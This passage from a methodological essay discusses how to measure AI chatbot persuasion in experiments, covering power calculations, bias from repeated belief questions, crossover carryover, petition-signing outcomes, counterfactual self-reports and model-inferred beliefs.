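With a single-probe schedule, researchers can track the average opinion through a conversation without asking anyone twice. Campbell and Stanley's separate-sample designs, in which one group answers before a treatment and a different group after it, are forerunners of this approach.

Suppose Ruth is in a study of four-turn chats. She answers once, either at the start or after one of the four turns, in either the persuasive or the control conversation. Five points and two conversations make ten groups. The number of people each group needs is:

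n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and d is the size of that effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.2, or 5 points if σ is 25, n is 392 people per group. The study needs two separate groups at each of the five times, or 3,920 people. If everyone answered all five times, 784 people would be enough, because the same two groups would be used each time.

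The two groups asked at the start have not chatted yet, so they should differ only by chance, and their combined ratings show opinion before the chat. At each later point, the difference between the persuasive and control groups is the treatment effect so far among people who had not given a rating before.

These numbers are enough to detect an effect at each point. Checking whether the effect grew between two turns means comparing two treatment effects, and detecting growth of 0.2 standard deviations takes 784 people per group, or 7,840 in all. Long conversations also require more groups if beliefs are measured after every turn. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked aloud with GPT-4o for about 10 minutes and 16 turns on average. Measuring beliefs at the start and after each of 16 turns would require 34 groups and 13,328 people, so choosing three or four points would be more practical.

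Researchers can measure the distortion from repeated questions by adding people who answer at every turn in both conversations. At each turn, the researchers compare the treatment effect among these people with the effect among people giving their first and only answer. The table shows invented treatment effects for such a study.

| When people answer | Asked once | Asked at every turn | Design effect |
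|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After turn 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After turn 2 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| After turn 3 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| After turn 4 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

The AI appeared to have almost stopped persuading people after its first message when they were asked at every turn, but responses from people asked only once showed that it was still persuading people at the end. This comparison is needed to tell whether the early leveling off in Moore and colleagues' study came from the conversation or from the questions.

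Adding 392 people to each conversation would bring the study to 4,704, but it could still detect only a large distortion. At a single turn, the distortion would have to be about 7 points for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Averaging over the four turns lowers this to about 5 points if repeated answers correlate at 0.8. Detecting the 4-point gap after turn 4 would take 1,225 people in each of the four groups compared at that turn. Researchers who care mainly about the final effect would therefore do better to put more people at turn 4 and fewer at the intermediate turns.

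The schedule works only if the question doesn't affect the conversation before it is asked. Researchers should choose each person's point at random before the chat and hide it from both the participant and the AI. Someone who knows a question could come at any moment may keep track of her opinion anyway, so it is better to tell participants only that the study includes some questions. The chat can end once the participant has answered, which avoids interrupting it and saves money.

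A single-probe study produces only an average curve, which can hide very different individual paths. For example, if the average rises by 5 points because a fifth of the people moved by 25, the standard deviation of the answers rises only from 25 to about 27. Researchers couldn't use this design to sort people into those who moved and those who didn't, as Moore and colleagues did.

Dropout can also distort the curve. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could leave after two turns and still be paid, and *DeliberationBench* let them stop anywhere between two and ten messages. Suppose that after turn 2, 80 of every 100 people average 60 and the other 20, who were not persuaded, average 40, which makes 56 overall. If those 20 leave before turn 3, the next group to answer will average 60, and the curve will rise by 4 points even if nobody changes their mind.

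A control group removes this error only if it loses the same kinds of people at the same points, which is unlikely when the topic is travel. Requiring everyone to complete all four turns would help, though some would still quit. Researchers can also ask people who leave early for their rating as they go, and count it at the turn when they were originally assigned to be asked. This keeps the groups comparable, and the result measures the effect of having the conversation available up to that turn, whether or not people continued that long.

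The same approach could show how long persuasion lasts. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes toward immigration policy right after a chat and again five weeks later. The treatment effect on a five-point scale fell from 0.363 to 0.206, so more than half remained. But everyone in the follow-up had answered right after the chat, which may have helped preserve the change. The researchers could have checked this by asking a random half only after five weeks. Dropout would be a larger problem over that time, since only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants completed the second survey.

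### Random assignment to few or many questions

Researchers sometimes ask fewer questions as a precaution. In *The AI's Poker Face*, people rated the main belief with a single question before the conversation, because several questions might have anchored them to their first position. This was sensible, but everyone got the same number of questions, so the study can't show whether it made a difference. Randomly assigning people different numbers of questions could show that.

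Comparing people who answer once with people who answer five times would mix up the effect of the number of answers with the effect of their timing. One solution is to toss a coin for each person at each of the four points before the final question to decide whether they answer there. Ruth might answer at the start and after turn 3, while someone else answers only after turn 1. Everyone answers after turn 4. For each earlier point, researchers then compare the treatment effect among people who answered there with the effect among people who didn't. The 19,600 people who would be enough to detect one 2-point design effect in a Solomon study can be used for all four points.

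This efficiency depends on the effects of the questions adding up, and they may not. Powell and Fazio found that the first few answers did the most to speed up recall, so one earlier question might lower the treatment effect by 2 points and any further questions might do nothing. Seven out of eight people who skip a particular point would then show the same loss as people who answer at that point, because they would have answered at another one. The analysis would estimate that each question lowers the treatment effect by only 0.25 points. The four estimates would total 1 point, half the real distortion.

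To avoid this, researchers can use three schedules: no earlier question, one at the start, or one at every point. Comparing the first two shows the effect of a single earlier question, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding the rest. Testing each schedule with two conversations makes six groups, and detecting a 2-point difference between any two schedules takes about 4,900 people per group, or 29,400 in total. Researchers who expect repeated questions to cause a larger distortion need fewer people, about 780 per group for a 5-point difference.

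### When leaving out the first question gives a better estimate

Mean squared error is one way to weigh the noise in a post-only estimate against the bias in a pre-post estimate. It is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, and it equals the squared bias plus the squared standard error. Here the true value is tau, the treatment effect on people who haven't answered beforehand.

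Suppose the first question shrinks the effect by 20 percent, the average in Jordan and colleagues' survey experiments, which didn't involve AI. If first and last answers correlate at rho, the two errors are:

post-only error = 4σ² / N

pre-post error = (0.2 × tau)² + 4σ² × (1 − rho²) / N

The pre-post design has the smaller error when the noise it removes, 4σ² × rho² / N, is greater than the squared bias it adds, 0.04 × tau². Rearranging gives:

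N < 100 × rho² × (σ / tau)²

For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the threshold is 100 × 0.64 × 25 = 1,600 people in total. With more people than that, the post-only design is better. The table gives the threshold for other effects when σ is 25 points and rho is 0.8. The last column assumes that the first question shrinks the effect by only 10 percent.

| True effect | Threshold, 20% attenuation | Threshold, 10% attenuation |
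|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 people | 1,600 people |
| 5 points | 1,600 people | 6,400 people |
| 2 points | 10,000 people | 40,000 people |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 people | 640,000 people |

Jordan and colleagues' simulation of a 0.2-standard-deviation effect agrees well with this. With about 400 people, the average error was 0.079 standard deviations for the post-only design and 0.052 for the design with repeated questions. With about 1,600 people, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.040 and 0.041 respectively.

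The formula assumes that half the people have each conversation, that answers are equally spread out in every group, that nobody drops out, and that both designs use the same number of people. It also assumes that researchers using the post-only design don't adjust for anything. If they adjust for age, party and other facts that correlate with the final answers at 0.5, and these facts don't help predict the final answers once the first answer is known, the threshold falls from 1,600 to 975.

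Extra questions also cost money. In an example from Diaz and Rossiter, adding four questions to a five-minute survey of 1,000 people raises the cost from about $1,333 to $1,600, so the original budget pays for only 833 people. That would lower the threshold from 1,600 to about 1,400. One rating before a ten-minute chat would add much less to the cost.

Researchers who only want to know whether an AI has any effect should usually still ask people twice. When answers before and after correlate at 0.8, a pre-post design reduces the standard error by 40 percent compared with asking only afterward. Even if it also reduces the measured effect by 20 percent, the effect is easier to distinguish from noise at any sample size. With that much attenuation, the pre-post design keeps its advantage as long as the correlation is above 0.6.

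In a very large study, a pre-post design can estimate the size of an AI's influence less accurately than a post-only design, even though its estimates are more precise. Suppose 77,000 people take part, about as many as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and the AI's true effect is 10 points, but asking people beforehand lowers the average estimate to 8. The standard error would be about 0.2 points with the post-only design and about 0.1 points with the pre-post design, so the gain in precision would be much smaller than the 2-point bias.

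Even in a smaller study, a single result can be precise enough for bias from the first question to matter. In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side of the minimum wage question by 16.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. If the first question had reduced the effect by a fifth, the effect without it would have been 20.9 points, well outside the margin of error.

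But large studies also compare many models and prompts, and the threshold applies to each comparison separately. If two models differ by 2 points, asking twice gives the better estimate of that difference until the two groups together have about 10,000 people. For the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues' models gained from personal information, the threshold would be more than 200,000. A study with tens of thousands of people can therefore get a better estimate of the overall effect by asking once, but a better estimate of the differences between models by asking twice.

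Researchers can use different question schedules for different people in the same study. In the study of 77,000 people, they could skip the first question for about 5,000, half of them in each conversation. This would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point design effect, because the estimate from everyone else would be so precise. A separate Solomon study with equal groups would need about 13,300 people, even with adjustment for first answers. The larger study's comparisons between models would lose almost no precision, and researchers could directly estimate how much the first question had changed the result.

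## Ways to limit or estimate the distortion when questions must be repeated

Designs that ask each person only once can't show how Ruth's belief changes during a conversation. Moore and colleagues needed repeated answers from each person to see whose beliefs shifted early and whose moved back toward where they started, and to build their simulated person. Small studies also depend on repeated answers. With 100 people and a standard deviation of 25 points, a study that asks only at the end has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14-point effect. If first and last answers correlate at 0.8, asking both before and after gives the same chance of detecting an effect of about 8 points.

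Researchers who must repeat questions can try to reduce the influence of the earlier ones, or they can add an outcome measure that doesn't repeat them. Most of the evidence on how well these remedies work comes from survey research. No AI persuasion experiment appears to have tested any of them by random assignment.

### Moving or disguising the first question

Many researchers put the first question in a separate survey, days or weeks before the treatment. Jordan and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their own results whether this helps, because they asked all their questions in one short survey. Most studies of whether people remember their answers also repeated the question within a single survey, according to Rettig and Struminskaya (2023). Their paper, *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, extends this work to answers from a previous survey.

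A week's delay should make it harder for people to remember their exact rating and let any extra attention to the subject fade. It would probably do less to weaken their commitment to their earlier answers. When Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers, their views still leaned toward the altered answers a week later.

The delay also reduces the number of participants and the precision of the estimates. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' 2025 study, about two thirds of participants returned after five weeks. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 1,500 people to get 1,000 conversations. If they assign the conversations only after people return, this dropout doesn't make the groups different, but the results describe only the kind of people who come back. Opinions also drift in the meantime. If the correlation between first and last answers falls from 0.8 to 0.7,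 using the first answer cuts the standard error by 29 percent instead of 40 percent.

Filler questions are cheaper, but the evidence for them is weaker. Jordan and colleagues separated the two answers with up to six questions about the National Football League, along with their other experiments, and more separation did not reduce the attenuation. They still recommend adding some unrelated content when a survey has room, hoping it will make the first answer harder to recall.

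Researchers can also hide the question among others. If Ruth rates ten city policies, she won't know which one the AI will argue for. Jordan and colleagues' participants answered four opening questions on different subjects, and the average effect still shrank by a fifth, so a short list isn't enough. A longer list might work better before the chat, but it would help little during the chat, because the AI's arguments make it obvious which policy is being studied.

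There is slightly better evidence for changing the wording. In the Dutch experiment from 1980, answering questions beforehand affected later answers only when the two sets of questions were identical. Ruth could rate "The city should ban private cars from its center" before the chat and "Cars belong on downtown streets" after it. Other participants would get the statements in the opposite order. If answers to the two statements correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first answer still cuts the standard error by 20 percent.

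But rewording a question mainly helps prevent people from matching a number they remember. The new question can still start Ruth thinking about traffic, and Judd and colleagues found that answering questions about one issue made ratings of a related one more extreme. Rewording also makes it harder to track how one person's belief changes. If Ruth gives 45 on one statement and the equivalent of 56 on the other, some of the 11-point difference may come from the wording.

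### Fewer questions and hidden ratings

A researcher who wants to study how people's beliefs change during a chat may not need a rating after every message. Each participant could instead give ratings at two randomly chosen points out of the five in a four-turn chat. With 1,000 people, about 100 would answer at each possible pair of points, which is enough to estimate roughly how strongly opinions at those two points correlate. This shows whether people who agreed with the AI early tended to stay persuaded, even though no one's beliefs were recorded at every point.

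But if the first question causes nearly all the distortion, asking less often mostly loses information, so a study that cuts the number of questions should also randomly vary that number.

Researchers can easily hide earlier ratings. They can open the slider without a marker instead of at the last answer, and withhold the ratings from the AI so that it can't quote them back. This should make people less likely to match their earlier answers, but only if they don't remember them. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of participants their last rating, but if the two groups had similar results, that might be because everyone remembered their ratings anyway.

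### Asking people what they think the study is about

Some researchers ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing, then drop those who guessed correctly. Dropping them can create an apparent effect where none existed, because the conversation influences who guesses correctly.

Suppose the AI persuades nobody. 40 percent of participants are wary of persuasion and rate the car ban at 40 on average. The others average about 57, so the overall average is 50. All the wary participants guess the study's aim after a persuasive chat, but only a quarter of them do after a chat about travel. If everyone who guessed correctly is dropped, the average is 56.7 in the persuasive group and 51.1 in the control group, so the AI appears to have moved people by almost 6 points.

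Researchers can test whether guessing the study's aim distorts the results by randomly telling some participants the aim in advance. If knowing it barely changes the treatment effect, correct guesses are unlikely to explain the result. But this tests only whether people try to help or thwart the researchers, and participants who don't know the aim can still stick to their earlier answers.

### Giving each person both conversations

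Researchers can also get more out of a small sample by having each person take part in both conditions. Ruth might chat about the car ban and rate it, then chat about travel and rate the ban again, while other participants have the conversations in the opposite order. Liu and Zhang analyze what researchers estimate when they pool the answers from both rounds.

Let b1 and b2 be the average ratings that people would give in each round without any persuasion or carryover. Let c_P be the average carryover into the second round from having the persuasive conversation first, and c_C the average carryover from having the control conversation first. The persuasive group minus the control group is then:

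first round: (b1 + tau) − b1 = tau

second round: (b2 + tau + c_C) − (b2 + c_P) = tau + (c_C − c_P)

average of the two: tau + (c_C − c_P) / 2

The carryover gap is c_C − c_P. The first round has no carryover gap because nothing came before it, and by itself it is a post-only study. Pooling the rounds includes half the gap in the estimate.

Suppose b1 and b2 are both 50 and the AI's effect is 10 points. People who had the persuasive chat first still rate the ban 6 points higher after talking about travel. People who talked about travel first have already stated a view, which lowers their second answer by 2 points.

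| Order of conversations | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, then travel | 60 | 56 |
| Travel, then persuasive | 50 | 58 |

The effect is 10 points in the first round and 2 in the second, so the pooled estimate is 6. Carryover differs between the two orders by −2 − 6 = −8 points, which shifts the pooled estimate by half that amount, from 10 to 6. If both orders had produced a carryover of 6 points, the second ratings would have been 56 and 66, and the pooled estimate would have been 10.

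This design works poorly for persuasive conversations if both ratings concern the same subject, because the AI's influence often lasts for weeks. Using a different proposition in each round would avoid most of this carryover. It would also suit comparisons between two persuasive AIs, whose carryover is more likely to be similar.

### Why a failed test for carryover proves little

Researchers often test for a carryover gap and pool the rounds if it isn't significantly different from zero. Liu and Zhang show why this is a mistake, using the experiment by Clifford and colleagues on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor." With 453 people, that study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 on its three-point scale, but a carryover gap had to be 0.34 for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. A gap that size would bias the pooled estimate by 0.17, more than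 half of the 0.28 effect the study found.

To show the danger, they subtracted 0.20 from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. This created a carryover gap in the data and shrank the pooled effect by 0.10, over a third, but the test result was still not significant.

The test is weak because it compares two treatment effects, and when people's answers in the two rounds are positively correlated, the difference between those effects is estimated less precisely than either effect alone. That difference is also usually smaller than the treatment effect itself. A study large enough to detect a difference that matters can generally detect the treatment effect from its first round alone.

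Choosing the analysis based on the test also makes confidence intervals unreliable. With figures based on the welfare experiment, the 95 percent interval reported after this test contains the true effect 92.4 percent of the time if there is no gap, but only 43.3 percent if the gap is 0.19. Always pooling doesn't solve the problem, because if there is a gap, the interval narrows around the wrong number as the sample grows.

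Liu and Zhang recommend asking how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If t is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error, the answer, as a multiple of the pooled estimate, is:

smallest gap that removes significance = 2 × (1 − 1.96 / |t|)

For a pooled estimate of 6 points with a standard error of 1, this gives 1.35 times the estimate, or about 8 points. A gap of 8 points in the same direction as the effect would have added 4 points to the estimate. Subtracting those leaves 2 points, which is at the edge of significance. The researcher then has to argue that such a gap is implausible.

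They applied this to 25 significant effects from eight papers. The average threshold was 1.17 times the pooled estimate, while the gaps in the data averaged 0.35 times the estimate. Most conclusions that a treatment had an effect therefore look sound. The size of the effect is less certain, since half of 0.35 is still an error of about 18 percent. In five of the eight papers, the gap made the pooled estimate too small. Such an underestimate would concern someone testing an AI for dangerous influence, and the formula does not detect it because it tests only for gaps that could have produced a false effect.

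### From two rounds to many answers

Most AI persuasion studies give each person only one conversation, so the formula that uses half the gap doesn't apply to them. If a study scores only final answers, the score includes the whole difference in carryover between the groups, like the 2 points lost in the invented pre-post study.

In 14 of the 33 published papers that Liu and Zhang reviewed, everyone had the same first round, as in a pre-post study. This design avoids carryover from two different treatments, but Liu and Zhang acknowledge that it doesn't alone guarantee that the first question affects both groups equally.

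Asking is much less likely to affect both groups equally once questions come during the chat. After the first message, Ruth answers having just read the AI's case, while a control participant answers having just read about travel. If Ruth says 55, her answer may commit her to the AI's side, while a control participant who repeats 45 may become more attached to his old view. Each further question could then widen the gap between the groups, or, if Ruth is still below 50, her earlier answers could limit how far she moves toward the AI's side. Liu and Zhang's formal results cover two rounds, and they leave designs with many repeated tasks to future work.

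Their warning about weak tests does apply here, and so does the idea of a sensitivity analysis. If an AI scores 8 points when questions are repeated, and the alarm threshold from a post-only study is 9, repetition would only need to shrink the measured effect by 11 percent to hide an effect at the threshold. Jordan and colleagues found about twice that much shrinkage on average in surveys, so it would be unwise to treat the AI as safely below the threshold.

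### Petitions and donations

Researchers can also avoid repeating the belief question by measuring what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with British adults, one with 8,000 participants in September 2025 and one with 9,950 in March 2026. An AI tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Control participants chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

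People counted as signing a petition only if they entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in Study 1 and 19.7 points in Study 2. In Study 1, participants also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition, about 8 pence each. In Study 2, they were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to it.

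In Study 2, the AI also changed attitudes, raising support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organization by 0.18. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in Study 1, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in Study 2. Giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

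The experiments can't show whether the belief questions caused this gap, because they had no comparison group without those questions. Everyone rated the petition and the organization before the chat and again just before the chance to sign. People might have kept their ratings steady to look consistent, while their decisions about signing reflected how persuaded they were.

There are also good explanations that don't involve reactivity. The attitude effects came mostly from people who had not supported the petition at first, while the effects on behavior came mostly from existing supporters, who could sign without changing their minds. The AI was also trying to get signatures, so some people may have signed because it asked, without becoming more convinced. The researchers checked whether supporters had no room to move up the rating scale, and this did not explain the pattern.

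The low correlations are uncertain. With eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one between about −0.6 and 0.8. With 15 combinations, the compatible range for a measured 0.05 is about −0.5 to 0.5. Sampling noise in each estimated effect would also pull the measured correlations toward zero.

The belief questions may even have increased the effect on signing. One strategy in Study 2 led people from stating shared values to making explicit pledges, on the theory that they would then act consistently, and it raised signing by 20.6 points. A rating scale just before the petition could create similar pressure to act consistently. If more people in the persuasive group had just declared strong support, more of them would have felt that pressure.

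Researchers could test this by randomly omitting the belief questions for half of each group and comparing the effects on signing with and without them. If about half of people sign, detecting a change of 4 percentage points, a fifth of the effect in Study 2, would take about 19,600 participants. A study that measures only behavior requires far fewer participants and avoids distortion from earlier ratings. But it records only one act at the end, so it doesn't show what each person believed at the start or how that belief changed.

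### Asking what the answer would have been

Ruth could also estimate afterwards what she believed at the start. Pollsters have long asked people directly whether some piece of news made them more or less supportive of a politician. Graham and Coppock (2021) found in *Asking About Attitude Change* that such questions give badly misleading results, partly because people use them to express what they think now. For example, someone who already opposed a politician may say that a scandal made her less supportive, even if she would never have voted for him.

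They propose a counterfactual question instead. People first give their current opinion, then say how they would have answered without the information. The difference between the two answers is each person's own estimate of the information's effect. Ruth might rate the ban at 56 after the chat and say she would have answered 50 without the chat. Since the second question comes after her rating, it can't have changed that rating.

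Graham and Coppock compared answers to the direct and counterfactual questions with the results of randomized experiments on ten pieces of information, separately for Democrats and Republicans. The direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the counterfactual question did so in 3. According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper, in two of those three the effects were too small to distinguish from zero by either method. In the third, Democrats believed that a harassment accusation had lowered their support for a Republican legislator by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while the experiment found almost no change.

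Republicans, by contrast, underestimated the effect of the same accusation. They thought it had lowered their support for him by 1.1 points, but in the experiment it lowered their support by 2.0. The counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in six of the 20 comparisons. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the answers as people's beliefs about what influenced them. They also cite evidence that people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make an AI's influence look too small.

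This is a serious weakness in a study of manipulation, because people can't report influence they haven't noticed. It is also harder to imagine not having had a conversation than not having learned a single fact. Ruth would have to set aside both what the AI told her and the thoughts she had while replying.

A control group lets researchers check the guesses. Suppose people who talked with the persuasive AI average 60, and their guesses of what they would otherwise have answered average 54. If the control group averages 50, the AI moved people by 10 points but they noticed only 6. Comparing the randomly assigned groups still gives the treatment effect, and the extra question shows how much of it people recognize. Graham and Coppock suggest that individual estimates could also help researchers compare effects across kinds of people with less noise, though with some bias.

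### Reading beliefs from the chat

The least intrusive option is to ask nothing during the conversation and have a language model infer people's beliefs from what they write, as Jiang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. This gives an estimate of how each person's beliefs may have changed during the conversation. Researchers can also apply this method to past conversations.

People don't always write what they believe, though. Ruth may type "good point" out of politeness, or defend cars more strongly than she means to because she enjoys arguing. Moore and colleagues note that current models have trouble tracking how a person's mental state changes. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, models' predictions of belief change correlated with the actual changes at no more than 0.46, even though the models also had each person's first rating.

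A model that reads both sides of the chat may also use the quality of the AI's arguments to infer that the person was persuaded. Hiding the AI's messages would prevent this, but a reply such as "I suppose so" is hard to interpret without them.

A more basic problem is that people in the control group who chat about travel write nothing about cars, so the model has nothing to score. If the model scores each polite concession as a 5-point change of mind, that error appears only in the persuasive group and becomes part of the estimated treatment effect. To avoid this, the control conversation would have to cover the car ban without arguing for either side, but that discussion could change people's views too.

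Researchers can correct the average error by asking a random subset of participants for one rating at a random point. If the model's scores for these people average 64 and their own ratings average 59, the researchers can subtract 5 from everyone's score at that stage. They should do this separately for each conversation and turn, since the error may differ.

The correction doesn't make one person's estimated path accurate. If the model's scores correlate at 0.5 with people's own ratings, its typical error for one person is still about 22 points, compared with 25 for a researcher who ignores the chat and guesses the group average for everyone. Text scores that weak could help estimate average movement, but they couldn't show whether Ruth changed her mind after the second message.
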